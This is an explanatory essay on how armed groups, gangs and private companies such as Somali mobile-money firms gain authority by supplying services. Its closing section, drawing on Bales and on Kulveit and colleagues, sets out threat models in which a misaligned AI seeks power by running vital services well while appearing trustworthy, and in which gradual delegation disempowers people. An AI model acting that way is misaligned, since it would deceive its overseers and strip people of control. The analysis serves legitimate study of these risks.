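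Israel and the United States tried to keep Hamas out of aid distribution in Gaza. From May 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private organisation, handed out food at a few sites guarded by American contractors in areas the Israeli army controlled. The UN refused to take part because it considered the arrangement a breach of neutrality. The sites may have kept food from Hamas's officials, but by the end of July the UN human rights office had counted 859 people killed near them, and it attributed most of the killings of people seeking food to the Israeli military. The foundation disputed such accounts, and it closed that November.

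### What monitoring and digital aid have changed

Better tracking makes it easier to see where aid disappears. UN2720's *Monthly Infographic* (2025) reports that the UN's monitors for Gaza tracked about 47,426 pallets through 325 missions, nearly all at a border crossing or in warehouses. The monitors follow supplies only until workers prepare them for delivery, so they cannot see whether someone later takes the food from a family.

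Cash transfers avoid the risk of a gang robbing an aid lorry, and some agencies now send the money to recipients' phones through commercial payment companies. But a group can still take money from people once they have been paid. A confidential UN investigation that became public in 2023 found that landowners, local officials and members of the security forces were extorting displaced people in Mogadishu. It found that aid was being diverted at all 55 camps it examined, and some residents had to hand over as much as half of their cash aid or risk eviction. Donors may also neglect such risks. USAID awarded about $36 million for cash aid in the West Bank and Gaza in the 2024 financial year, but an audit by its Office of Inspector General found that the responsible bureau had not identified key fraud risks.

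Registering people by fingerprint or iris scan makes it harder to invent families or collect two rations under different names, but an official can still decide whom to register. It also gives armed groups a more useful list to demand, since the records may show where families live and how to reach them. An agency can keep the records from the local ruler, but then people have to trust a foreign organisation with them. The Houthis raised this objection when they resisted WFP's system in Yemen.

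## Does a stronger state push armed governors out?

Governments that want to get rid of an armed group often start by offering the same services. Brookings, for example, wants Lebanon's government to take over Hezbollah's social role while it tries to disarm the group. The reasoning is that people turn to armed groups for services the state fails to provide. Sicilians paid mafiosi because the law did not protect them, and many Afghans went to Taliban judges because the state's judges took bribes. If this reasoning is right, people should stop turning to armed groups once the state gives them honest courts and prompt police.

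Medellín does not fit this view well. The city has ample tax revenue, a professional civil service and about as many police per resident as Los Angeles. Yet roughly 350 gangs, known locally as combos, are spread across nearly all of its poor and middle-income neighbourhoods.

### Gang and state on the same block

A typical combo has 15 to 40 salaried members, holds a few square blocks and earns most of its money by selling drugs there. In 2019 Blattman and colleagues asked nearly 7,000 residents and businesses how often the gang and the state responded to 17 common problems, from noise to robbery. They put the answers on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), and scored opinions of the gang and the state in a similar way.

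| Average score, from 0 to 1 | State | Gang |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the 17 problems overall | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Responds when someone is making noise | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Responds when someone refuses to pay a big debt | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Is easy to contact | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Responds quickly | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Is trusted, fair and satisfactory | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The state does slightly more overall and people think better of it, but the gang is easier to reach. Apart from the police, few city officials work outside office hours, and many are on contracts that lapse every December and January, while the gang is always there. The gang can also do things the state isn't allowed to do, such as expelling an abusive husband from the neighbourhood. But some gangs openly favour whoever hires them or has the best connections.

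The fees are low. Residents who paid gave a median of about $1 a week, and businesses about $2, or roughly 3% of their profits. In neighbourhoods where the gang charged fees, only a quarter of businesses and a tenth of residents said they had to pay. Although 89% of businesses disapproved of the fees, only 27% thought they were too high, compared with 54% who thought the city's taxes were too high. About half of respondents expected the gang to threaten or assault anyone who refused to pay, and the rest expected it only to stop protecting that person.

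Just 46% agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the gang. Some of the others were satisfied with its work, and some feared what might happen if it left.

### Why a gang might respond to police by governing more

Blattman and colleagues use a simple model of how a gang responds when the state expands. The gang sells order to residents, who will pay less for it if the state also provides some, so a gang that lived on fees alone would cut back. But a gang that sells drugs also keeps order, as Rio's factions do, to give the police less reason to come and disrupt its sales. That benefit can grow as the police come closer.

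In the model, each extra unit of state services changes the amount of order the gang provides by:

(λπ − γ) / (2β − δπ)

Here π is what the gang would earn from drugs and its other businesses if it had perfect control of the block. The term γ measures how far the state's services can replace the gang's, and β measures how fast the price of protection falls as the gang supplies more. The term λ measures how much a greater state presence increases the protection that an extra unit of gang order gives the drug income. δ is normally negative, because each further unit of order protects less than the one before.

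Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ and β are both 1, λ is 0.1 and δ is −0.1. A gang with no drug income cuts its services by half a unit for every unit the state adds. If its drug income is 10, the two motives cancel out and the gang keeps its services the same. If its drug income is 20, the gang adds a quarter of a unit for every unit the state adds.

This reversal requires λ to be positive, which in the simplest version of the model happens only where the gang already provides more order than the state. Where the state provides much more order than the gang, extra effort gains the gang little. That may be why combos rarely govern Medellín's rich neighbourhoods, although many of their best customers live there.

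### The borders of 1987

In 1987, Medellín's city council redivided the city from six areas into 16, each with its own police station and offices for settling disputes. Two neighbouring blocks that had used the same station could now have stations at very different distances. Blattman and colleagues compared such blocks because police stations are often in places that already differ from the rest of a city, so simply comparing blocks near and far from them would prove little.

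The difference became more important as the state grew. Between 1985 and 2007, the city's security spending per resident rose from about $2 to nearly $40, adjusted for inflation. The researchers paired surveyed blocks on opposite sides of the new borders, all within 300 metres of them. In the median pair, the change had left one block about 400 metres closer to its state offices than the other.

Three decades later, being 400 metres closer was associated with 23% more gang rule. Residents also found the gang about 17% more accessible. They reported about 11% more state services, though that increase was not statistically significant. Gangs responded most strongly in areas whose location suggested a profitable drug trade, especially those near wealthier neighbourhoods. They hardly responded where the prospects for drug sales were worst.

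In the survey, residents of blocks closer to the state lived under more gang rule but, on average, did not think more highly of the gang. This contradicts gang members' claim that governing also made residents loyal. "The neighbors love us, do not rat us out to the cops," one had said. Near the drug markets, being closer to the state lowered residents' opinion of both the gang and the state. Residents there disliked the addicts and outsiders whom the trade attracted, and keeping order may have limited the damage to the gang's reputation. The gangs' other motive for governing, keeping the police away, is more plausible, but Medellín has no records of police movements to test it.

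Many of the study's paired blocks lie inside a single gang's territory, so it mainly shows that gangs put more effort into the side nearer the police, not that the city's investment increased gang rule overall. There are also no block-level records of gangs from before 2019, although the paired blocks matched on 15 of 17 other characteristics. Even so, if gangs were filling a gap left by the state, there should have been less gang rule on the nearer blocks, and the researchers found more.

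Medellín also tried to close the gap directly by greatly increasing non-police services in 40 of 80 small neighbourhoods for 20 months. On average, this did not improve the state's legitimacy, and the gangs did not react. Opinions of the state improved where it was already fairly capable. Where it had been weak, it raised expectations it could not meet, and opinions got worse.

### The rest of Latin America

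Uribe, Lessing and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in the 2020 Latinobarómetro. They found that 14% of respondents in 18 countries lived where criminals kept order or reduced crime, slightly more than in Lessing's earlier count from that survey. That would be 77–101 million people, or 67–90 million after an adjustment for possible flaws in the samples. The true number could well be higher, since a more detailed 2023 survey in Colombia put the share there at 15%, compared with 9% in the Latinobarómetro.

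The researchers then compared people whose local criminals governed in some form with people whose local criminals did not. The first group was less likely to think the police were corrupt and more likely to live in districts with many police stations, military bases, schools, hospitals and post offices per resident. Gangs therefore seem to govern more often where the state is more present.

This correlation has several possible causes. A growing local economy might attract both government investment and drug dealers. Gang rule might also bring in the state, if calm streets help residents to demand services, as in La Yogona. Uribe and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the state's presence leads gangs to govern, but their evidence of cause and effect comes from Medellín. In a policy note based on their research, Lessing, Uribe and colleagues (2025, in *Gobernanza criminal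 en América Latina*) warn governments that simply adding police and services can backfire. They recommend local justice, civilian mediators for everyday disputes and investigations of the gangs' finances.

Montevideo is a counterexample, because residents there usually take everyday problems to schools, clinics and municipal offices rather than to gangs. Tiscornia, Pérez Bentancur and colleagues (2024), in *In the Crevices of the State*, identified 36 criminal groups that had operated in 24 of the capital's 62 neighbourhoods over a decade. From 66 interviews and a survey, they concluded that the groups controlled drug markets and little else. One interviewee said the groups were "not well-organized enough to be involved in other things."

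Despite the strong state, these gangs threaten neighbours and drive families out of their homes to take over the buildings. Tiscornia and colleagues think that police crackdowns, which became much more frequent in 2018 and 2019, broke up groups and produced new ones that fought each other. Their evidence for how common gang rule is is weaker, because they recruited survey respondents through Facebook, with a smartphone as a raffle prize.

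Timing may explain some of the difference between the two cities. Uruguay's welfare state was decades old when its drug gangs appeared, while the state in Medellín expanded into neighbourhoods that already had gangs. It may be easier for a state to prevent gangs from starting to govern than to replace gangs that already do.

### Rio's police units

In December 2008, Rio de Janeiro opened its first Pacifying Police Unit, or UPP, in the favela of Santa Marta. After earlier raids, the police had left and the gang had come back. Under the new policy, the government usually announced an occupation in advance, which gave armed men time to leave without a battle. Special forces then took the favela, and a permanent unit of newly trained officers moved in. The stated aim was to end the gangs' armed control, and officials accepted that some drug dealing would continue. By 2014 there were 38 units.

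At first the policy largely removed rifles from the streets of many occupied favelas. Killings by police across the state fell from about 1,330 in 2007 to just over 400 in 2013, but the units covered only a small part of the state and cannot account for the whole decline. *Killing in the Slums* found that the units' effect on security varied greatly with the kind of criminal rule they disrupted.

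The police took over some of the gangs' role. A unit's commander could refuse permission for a street party, and residents had little say in his decisions. The promised investment in drains, housing and jobs was slow and patchy. In July 2013 officers in Rocinha, one of the largest favelas, detained a bricklayer named Amarildo de Souza, who was never seen again. A court later convicted 12 officers over his torture and death. The case badly damaged the claim that the new police were different.

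Gangs had meanwhile begun to fight their way back, and from 2016 a financial crisis left the state struggling to pay its police. In 2018 the authorities decided to close or merge about half of the units. Killings by police rose to more than 1,800 in 2019. The policy had also mostly left the militias alone, placing only one unit in a favela that a militia had controlled. Drug gangs and militias still rule much of the city.

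The October 2025 raid took place in Alemão and Penha, two groups of favelas that the security forces had occupied in 2010 as a showpiece of pacification. About 2,500 officers went in to arrest members of the Comando Vermelho and then left. They seized more than 90 rifles, but the faction's most wanted local leader escaped. The raid killed many of the gang's men but put nobody in their place to keep order or settle quarrels, so the faction needed only to recruit replacements to stay in control. The earlier policy of stationing police permanently had at least changed who ruled for several years.

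### El Salvador's emergency

El Salvador went much further. Its main gangs, MS-13 and the two factions of Barrio 18, lived largely by extorting shops, bus companies and households. People could not safely cross from one gang's area into another's. Blattman and colleagues cite research showing that these gangs provided little order and rarely settled disputes. They suggest this is because El Salvador has almost no retail drug trade, so the gangs had little other income to protect by keeping residents content.

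In late March 2022, gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people in three days. Journalists at the newspaper El Faro traced the killings to the collapse of a secret pact between the gangs and President Nayib Bukele's government, which denied making one. The legislature declared a state of emergency that suspended the right to a lawyer on arrest and let the police hold people for 15 days before bringing them to a judge. It then renewed the measure month after month. By late 2025 the authorities had arrested about 90,000 people in a country of some six million.

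The gangs' rule collapsed. The official homicide rate had already fallen from over 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 18 in 2021, and by 2024 it was about 2. These figures leave out people killed in clashes with the police, but those deaths are far too few to explain the decline. Shopkeepers stopped paying the gangs, and residents could visit relatives in areas they had avoided for years. Bukele won re-election in 2024 with about 85% of the vote, although the constitution had long been understood to forbid a second consecutive term.

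The state that replaced the gangs can imprison almost anyone. Police arrested people because of tattoos, old records or anonymous tips, so a neighbour with a grudge could have an innocent man jailed. Kalyvas describes the same danger in civil wars. Bukele said in November 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people. Local rights groups have counted more than 400 deaths in custody, and judges have approved trials of hundreds of defendants at once. Families who feared the gangs may now fear the police as well, and they have no independent court to protect them.

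The gangs had not regained their territory by the end of 2025, so this success has lasted longer than most. It depends on keeping a very large number of people in prison, and nobody knows what would happen if many of them were released.

El Salvador's experience is consistent with the results from Medellín. Blattman and colleagues accept that a huge increase in state power could crowd out a gang that a moderate increase would provoke, and gangs without much drug income have less reason to resist. Ecuador's gangs are richer because they help move cocaine to Europe and the United States. Ecuador's government sent the army against them in January 2024, but 2025 was the country's deadliest year on record.

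Cutting the gangs' income is also risky. If Medellín legalised cannabis or treated more addicts, its combos would earn less from drugs and might shrink. But they would also have less reason to keep the peace, and Blattman and colleagues fear that they might treat residents more as El Salvador's gangs did.

### Small projects in Iraq

Unlike gangs, rebels who fight the state seldom depend on a few drug corners that good order would protect, so public services might weaken rebels even though they would not weaken a combo. The American occupation of Iraq provides some evidence.

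Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, argue that services reduce violence by encouraging residents to inform on insurgents. American and Iraqi government forces could defeat any insurgents they found, but they needed residents to identify them. In their model, residents get the full benefit of a new clinic or water supply only if the government controls the area, so they have a reason to inform even if they feel no gratitude. A project that would benefit them just as much under the rebels would not reduce violence.

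The United States spent at least $29 billion on rebuilding Iraq between March 2003 and the end of 2007. Berman and colleagues focused on about 30,000 small projects, worth about $3 billion, that military commanders paid for to meet local needs. These projects cost about $104,000 and took three months on average, while the others cost $678,000 and took nearly eight. The researchers compared the spending with almost 169,000 attacks on American and Iraqi forces across the country's 104 districts from 2004 to 2008.

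Spending on small projects went with fewer attacks once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between districts and for local conditions. Without those adjustments, districts that received more money had more attacks, because commanders spent more where there was more violence. The benefit was greatest for the smallest projects and from 2007 onwards, when the United States sent extra troops to protect the population. The researchers found little sign that the larger reconstruction schemes reduced violence.

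The date matters because other things changed too. In Anbar province, local leaders decided in late spring 2006 to share information with American and Iraqi forces. Violence there rose briefly that June and July, then fell steadily until the end of 2007 and stayed low. Commanders may also have started projects in places they already expected to become calmer. Child, in *Hearts and minds cannot be bought*, found that the same programme had no discernible effect on violence in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2009.

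The drop in attacks on soldiers also does not show that the Iraqi state had taken over the insurgents' authority. The state relied heavily on American troops to hold territory, and they left at the end of 2011. In June 2014 the Islamic State, which had grown out of the Iraqi insurgency, captured Mosul and soon set up its own courts and tax offices.

### After the FARC

In Colombia, a peace agreement removed the armed governor. The FARC signed it in 2016, and most of its fighters gave up their weapons the following year. This dismantled the rules and courts that many villages had lived under for decades. In *Gone with the Rebels*, Gutiérrez and Voyvodic follow three areas where people used their experience of the old order to shape a new one.

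Village community action councils, in which residents organise local works and settle disputes, often survived the FARC's departure. The FARC had frequently backed these councils by making households attend meetings and join in shared work. When it left, the councils lost the armed backing for their decisions. The ComunPaz programme tried to make the state the councils' partner in the FARC's place.

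Blair and colleagues assigned 72 of 149 communities to the programme at random. Over three months, each held four one-day workshops for police officers, council members, residents and the municipal officials who handle minor offences. Participants learned who was responsible for which disputes, agreed on a procedure for dealing with them, and posted it in a public place. In the communities without the programme, only one council leader in eight even knew how to contact the municipal official.

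About seven months after the workshops, the programme had cut the share of local leaders who reported an unresolved dispute in their community from about 58% to 49%. Reports of violent disputes fell from about 20% to 15%, a change just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Residents were about half as likely to believe that their neighbours took disputes to armed groups.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because few people in either set of communities relied on armed groups to begin with. Residents also didn't take more disputes to the police or the councils, so it is unclear how the programme reduced the number left unresolved. Perhaps people settled more of them privately because they knew a workable procedure existed.

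ComunPaz tested a way to keep new rulers out after the old one had gone. Armed groups were active in 23 of the 72 communities at some point during the study, but none had yet taken control. Blair and colleagues left out municipalities where fighting or an armed group's rule would have endangered participants, and those are where the state has done worst since 2016. In Catatumbo, near the Venezuelan border, a FARC splinter group and an older guerrilla force, the National Liberation Army, both expanded after the agreement. In January 2025 they went to war with each other, and more than 50,000 people fled their homes.

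## Services without soldiers: private digital platforms in fragile states

Medellín's combos collect debts but also carry guns, so it is hard to tell how much of their authority comes from being needed. Private companies make a cleaner comparison because they have at most a few guards to protect their equipment. In several fragile states, they provide money transfers, internet access or news that the government does not.

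Customers may depend on a platform company without having to obey it. The company has bargaining power if it can get better terms, such as a lower tax, because refusing would hurt the other side. It has authority only if people treat its decisions as binding, including decisions that go against them. A city might depend on a water company that still has to charge the price the mayor sets.

### How Somalia came to pay by phone

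When Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, the state banks collapsed too, and hundreds of thousands of people lost their savings. *War, Peace and the Circulation of Mobile Money Across the Somali Territories* (Iazzolino and Stremlau, 2023) traces what replaced them. Money transfer firms called hawalas brought in dollars from relatives abroad through networks of agents, who often belonged to the same clan. Businesspeople with links to militias had Somali shillings printed overseas. The head of Hormuud, the largest telecoms company in south-central Somalia, later said that 98% of the currency was counterfeit, according to Garowe Online's *Centring Somalia’s mobile money ecosystem in global debates*.

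In 2001 the largest hawala belonged to the Barakaat conglomerate. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States accused Barakaat of links to al-Qaeda and froze its assets. Thousands of customers could no longer reach their savings, and a British-American joint venture cut off Barakaat's international phone service. The United States had brought down the group without using soldiers, and its accusation later proved unfounded.

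Hormuud began in Mogadishu in 2002, using what was left of Barakaat. It launched mobile money in 2009 and now calls the service EVC Plus. Customers keep dollars in an account on their phones and send them to other people's accounts.

Payrolls helped it spread. Employers who paid in dollars had to compete for banknotes at the start of every month, so agents persuaded them to pay wages by phone. Workers then wanted to spend the money without turning it back into cash. Shops also had reason to accept it because they struggled to give change for part of a dollar. As more shops joined, accounts became more useful to workers, and the growing number of workers with accounts gave other shops a reason to join.

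About 73% of Somalis over 16 used mobile money at least once a month, according to a household survey described in The Conversation. The World Bank (2018) estimated that all providers together handled 155 million transactions a month, worth $2.7 billion. These figures are old and may be unreliable. Dawan Africa (2026) reports that EVC Plus, the most widely used service, handled just over $3 billion in a year, about a tenth of the World Bank's national total when annualized. Many farmers and herders still use shillings.

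On 2 September 2026 Hormuud's mobile money service, EVC Plus, broke down, and customers who tried to buy goods or send money got an error message. Many small businesses were very vulnerable to the outage because they take almost no cash, according to Kaab TV's *EVC Plus Outage Disrupts Transactions Across Somalia* (2026). Hormuud gave no immediate explanation.

### What the company can decide

The best account of how such a company treats its customers comes from Somaliland, the self-declared independent region in the north, where Hormuud's sister company Telesom runs a similar service called Zaad. *Courts, Clans and Companies* (Stremlau and Osman, 2015) describes how Zaad's staff handle money sent to the wrong number. They freeze it in the recipient's account and ask the recipient to return it. If that fails, the staff take it back without consent. They can also block accounts and look up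 a customer's call history.

No outside body supervised these powers. Telesom's main reason for restraint was the risk of losing customers' trust, but customers could not easily leave. One businessman said, "we can't afford the cost of leaving the network." Another user withdrew his money whenever his balance reached $500 because he did not know whom he could sue if it disappeared.

Telesom does not need soldiers to reverse a payment, because it keeps the accounts. It has much less power when people disagree about what a payment was for. In January 2014 a widow, Muna, sent $195 through Zaad to a businessman, Abdi, for flour that never arrived. Zaad's records could show that she had paid but not whether he had delivered. Police eventually arrested Abdi, and a clan elder who already thought him dishonest decided he was guilty. Abdi's brother had paid Muna $50. The elder collected another $110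 from members of the clan and told her to forgive the remaining $35. He let Abdi stay in prison even after settling the case.

Telesom routinely sends contested cases to the police, the courts or clan elders. Iazzolino and Stremlau say that mobile money companies exercise "functional sovereignty", meaning they take over some of the work of a state. The term fits the reversal of a mistaken payment fairly well. But Telesom has authority only over its own accounts, and in Muna's case a clan elder decided who owed what.

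### Taking orders from al-Shabaab

In October 2010 al-Shabaab ordered Hormuud and its sister companies to end mobile money by 31 January 2011. In the order, titled *Statement Regarding the Closure of Mobile Money Transfer (MMT) Service in Somalia*, the group warned that customers would become "hostages" to the service and that Western politicians could shut it down, as they had shut down Barakaat.

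The ban was unpopular, and al-Shabaab soon relaxed it. But the largest permitted transfer fell from $2,000 to $200, then rose to $300. According to Dawan Africa, Hormuud also stopped showing customers' names. Iazzolino and Stremlau think al-Shabaab objected to mobile money because it could not monitor the payments. A security editor quoted by Dawan Africa thinks al-Shabaab feared that its enemies could monitor them. The order supports the editor's view, since al-Shabaab complained in it that the service helped the campaign against terrorist financing.

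In February 2014 the Somali telecom company Hormuud switched off mobile internet on al-Shabaab's orders. The interior minister had warned companies not to cooperate, but the service stopped even in the capital. Mogadishu's mayor said company officials had told him that fighters forced staff at gunpoint to shut it down. "We are just business people and cannot confront an armed group's orders," a Hormuud official told the journalist Ahmed Osman, who reported the shutdown in *Somalia Powerless to Stop Al-Shabaab Mobile Internet Shutdown* (2014).

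Al-Shabaab has also made Hormuud shut down its whole network in some districts. Dawan Africa reported that during one shutdown, which lasted at least a month, families had to travel elsewhere to withdraw their money. Al-Shabaab had warned that mobile money would make hostages of its users, but in this case its own order made their money harder to reach.

Smaller forces can do the same in the areas they control. In April 2011 a Sufi militia barred Hormuud from its part of central Somalia for failing to pay $2,000 a month, then let it return after a few weeks. Dawan Africa (2026) reports that in January 2026 Hormuud accused Kenyan troops of destroying a network site in the south, seven years after a similar incident at the same place.

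### Taking orders from the government, and refusing them

The government has gained more control over Hormuud as it has won back cities. In 2021 the central bank gave the company Somalia's first mobile money licence. Hormuud now shows the recipient's full name before a payment goes through. In the first half of 2025 the authorities had 575 phone numbers deactivated and 88 merchant accounts closed for alleged links to terrorism, according to SONNA's *Somalia Intensifies Crackdown on Terrorist Financing Networks*. Al-Shabaab has warned banks and transfer firms not to expose their clients.

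Anyone who can give a company orders can use its power to freeze money, even against people who are not terrorists. In April 2024 two banks suspended the accounts of a Somali journalists' union because a court ordered them to, according to CPJ's *Somali authorities investigate media rights group, freeze its accounts* (2024).

Hormuud does sometimes refuse demands for customer data. In January 2024, armed agents of NISA, Somalia's intelligence service, raided its offices and demanded customers' payment records. Hormuud refused, and NISA detained several staff. Members of parliament then moved to remove NISA's director, and the president cut short a trip to deal with the crisis. The two sides later resolved the dispute.

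It is unclear how much Hormuud's importance protected it. NISA said it was investigating employees with links to terrorism. But Kaab TV's *Somalia’s NISA raids Hormuud Telecom, Salaam Bank amidst business related row* reports allegations that NISA's director had a stake in a rival company, so some politicians may have been objecting to corruption. In the preceding months, bombings had killed eight Hormuud employees after the company refused to buy equipment through an agent that the telecoms regulator's head partly owned. Nobody has shown who was responsible for them.

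The company's taxes are better evidence of its bargaining power. *Tax dealings* (Sahgal, 2025) draws on 110 interviews to explain why Somali telecoms companies pay so little tax. Their contributions rose from $3.9 million in 2014 to $42.8 million in 2021, but they negotiated the amount instead of paying a fixed rate. The government needed their money, since its total domestic revenue in 2022 was $262.7 million, and it was too weak to insist on more. The companies were willing to pay something because a state that looked functional could get debt relief and foreign finance, from which they also hoped to profit.

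A 2025 law sets a tax rate of 18% for large businesses, though it had not taken effect when Sahgal wrote. That October a new regional government in the north-east complained that Telesom and three other companies had refused to pay its taxes. Somali companies can evidently resist a weak tax office much more easily than they can resist men who can kill their engineers.

### Banking and satellite internet in Sudan

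Only 15% of Sudanese people had bank accounts before the war between the army and the RSF began in April 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2025). In the cities, many people already paid with Bankak, the Bank of Khartoum's app. The war wrecked much of the banking system, partly because both sides attacked banks to deprive each other of cash, as ACAPS's *Implications of financial blockages in Sudan* (2023) explains. Millions of people could then access their money only through Bankak.

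The app stopped working for up to four days in May 2023, leaving people unable to buy food or pay for transport away from the fighting. Early in the war, even when the app worked, people paid informal fees of 10% to 50% to withdraw cash, according to CGAP's *Sudan Dispatch*.

In February 2024, phone and internet services failed across much of Sudan. The RSF controlled the telecoms companies' headquarters in Khartoum, and its soldiers had threatened a blackout unless engineers reconnected Darfur, according to sources quoted by The New Daily (2024). An RSF source denied involvement.

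Starlink, the satellite internet service from Elon Musk's SpaceX, works without local phone masts. Smugglers brought its dishes into Sudan through Libya, South Sudan and Eritrea, despite a government ban. Most people could not afford a dish, so many bought time on someone else's. An hour cost about $2.50, and as much as $6 in some areas, according to Global Voices' *Starlink in Sudan* (2024).

Satellite internet in Sudan depended on dishes that armed men could reach. RSF fighters who controlled some of the connections took up to 25% of digital payments, according to Telegraph.ng's *With no cash, Sudanese turn to barter, credit*. In the Darfur city of El Geneina, the local administration charged commercial operators about $100 a year. A network engineer told the Sudan Tribune that, after going online, some displaced people received threats accusing them of contacting the army. After advancing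 into part of Omdurman, the army gave residents there satellite access.

In April 2024, SpaceX warned customers that it would disconnect Starlink dishes in countries where it had no licence. Aid groups asked it to spare Sudan, where the dishes stayed in use. SpaceX could have cut off a whole town, but it could not stop fighters from charging people who queued to get online.

### Identity and news

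Companies can also take over the job of recording who people are. Somalia long had no working national identity card, so Hormuud's agents checked new customers against records from local authorities. The government now wants that job back. It planned to require a national ID for every SIM card by 2026, but only 20% of adults had an ID by late 2024. Strict enforcement could cut millions of people off from their money.

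In Kenya, a much stronger state, the company behind the cryptocurrency Worldcoin scanned the irises of about 350,000 people to give them digital IDs. Many came for tokens worth around $50. The government suspended the scans in August 2023, and a court later ordered the company to delete the data. The company had little leverage because hardly anyone needed its ID for anything besides the tokens.

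Facebook became far more important in Myanmar. Until 2012 the government censored newspapers before publication, and for years a SIM card had cost hundreds of dollars or more. By 2018 about 20 million of the country's more than 50 million people were using Facebook, and for many of them it was the main source of news. The president's office announced his resignation on Facebook.

In Myanmar, Facebook decided which posts stayed up, and it was slow to remove incitement against the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority. In August 2018 it removed the account of the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing. He kept control of the army and seized power in February 2021, which Facebook's rules did nothing to prevent. Within days his government ordered telecoms companies to block Facebook. Many people got round the block with software that disguised their connections, so the generals could not fully replace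 what Facebook offered.

### Threatening to leave

A company that people need might get its way by threatening to withdraw. The clearest example comes from Australia, which is not a fragile state. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news there to protest a bill that would make it pay publishers. The block also emptied the pages of some health departments and emergency services. Within a week the government offered amendments, including one requiring the minister to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the new rules to it. Facebook restored the news, and parliament passed the amended law.

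Facebook had enough bargaining power to change the bill but not to stop it. It could also make its threat safely, because nobody in Australia was going to hold its staff at gunpoint or seize its servers.

Clear successes of this kind are hard to find in fragile states, and one prominent departure achieved little. Telenor, a Norwegian company with about 18 million customers in Myanmar, decided to leave after the 2021 coup, having come under pressure to activate surveillance equipment. In 2022 it sold its business to a Lebanese group whose local partner had links to the military. The generals no longer had to deal with a reluctant company, and the masts and customers' records stayed in the country under the new owners.

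### What force adds

A company with armed force could protect its masts, collect money from people who have already emptied their accounts, and refuse orders from other armed men. Al-Shabaab can do all of this in the places it controls, which is why its judges can settle a land dispute. Telesom has no such force, so it has to refer a dispute over flour to someone else.

A company without armed force can survive a war and even profit from it. Iazzolino and Stremlau point out that every side in Somalia's conflict needs mobile phones, so each has a reason to let the phone companies operate. The companies' customers also give them some protection, since al-Shabaab dropped its ban on mobile money when the ban proved unpopular.

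A company can also gain political influence by helping people who have an army. Dahabshiil, now the largest Somali hawala, supported the rebels fighting the central government in the north in the 1980s by sending them contributions through clan elders. After the rebels won and Somaliland declared independence, Dahabshiil helped pay for its infrastructure and became a favoured partner of the new government. It had more say in public life than most companies get, but it still relied on that government to keep order.

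## Could an AI that supplies vital services gain entrenched authority?

Somalia's phone companies became vital to their customers without gaining much power to command them. But an AI system could provide far more than payments. One system might one day advise patients, assess benefit claims, settle billing disputes and manage a city's water supply, and people who relied on it for all of these might find it hard to refuse its decisions.

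Any answer to this question rests on analogy, because no well-documented case shows an AI system holding the kind of authority that al-Shabaab or Medellín's gangs hold. The nearest cases are chatbots and government software, which people can still overrule or switch off. The analogy is imperfect because armed groups consist of people, who need food and money and usually want to stay alive.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that surviving humans would be permanently disempowered only if they had lost meaningful influence over important decisions and had no realistic way to get it back. A looser test works for a single provider. An AI has entrenched authority if people treat its decisions as binding and cannot realistically overrule or replace it for a long time. An AI that schedules a hospital's operations does not meet this test if the hospital could go back to its old system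 next week.

### Three ways it could happen

An AI might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) gives the usual reason to worry about this. Money and control of technology help with almost any goal, so a capable system with its own goals may try to acquire them. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. If a system did seek power, running a vital service well would be a sensible way to gain it, and for years its behavior might look just like a trustworthy system's.

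People might also rule through an AI. A government could use one to decide who gets food or housing, and punish its critics by withholding them. The government would hold the authority, and the AI would be a tool, like al-Shabaab's receipt books.

An AI could also gain entrenched authority without anyone planning it. Officials, firms and households might each hand over one task at a time because the AI is cheaper or better, until few people know how to do the work or how to challenge the results.

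These situations call for different precautions. A shutdown switch helps against a misaligned AI, but it doesn't protect people from a government that rules through an AI, because the government controls the switch. If a society has gradually delegated vital services to an AI over years, people might not dare to use the switch even if it works.

Bales separates domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do, from incapacitation, in which people can no longer build a decent life. He uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. A generous provider could keep everyone healthy and well housed but leave them no say in that direction. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

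### Why rulers need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that unplanned delegation could be enough. In their view, governments and economies serve people only partly because of votes and consumer choice. Governments also need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

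If AI did this work, rulers would have less reason to treat people well. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention. They expect competition to push governments and firms in this direction, because those that insist on human oversight would fall behind. If the state supported people who lost their jobs, citizens who used to fund the government could come to depend on it for their income, which would give it economic power over them.

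By the same reasoning, an AI differs in an important way from Olson's stationary bandit, who restrains himself because he lives off his subjects' output. His restraint depends heavily on the value of that output. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate Olson's theory, a secure ruler does best by spending 25 on order. If his subjects' work becomes worth a tenth as much, he does best by spending only 0.25, a hundredth of the original amount.

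A large income from machines would not by itself change that calculation, because the ruler would still gain from whatever his subjects produced. The comparison with oil states is therefore weaker than it looks. The danger comes when people's work loses its value, or when the ruler has a more profitable use for the land and energy people need, and Kulveit and colleagues expect both to happen.

An AI that needed nothing from people would also lack the bandit's reason to rob them. How it treated people would depend on its goals and on whoever had set those goals, which is a much less dependable protection than a bandit's self-interest. For now, AI companies need paying customers, and their data centres need technicians, chips and electricity, so the companies, though not necessarily their software, have some reason for restraint.

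### What an AI could do better

Medellín's gangs are useful partly because they respond when city offices are closed. An AI service could respond at any hour, to thousands of people at once. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a human expert needs years of training, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power. Operators can also update every copy quickly. If people can keep such systems under control, the systems will not take bribes or build a following of their own. An AI also has no relatives to favour, whereas the Taliban had to rotate their judges to keep them from favouring local families.

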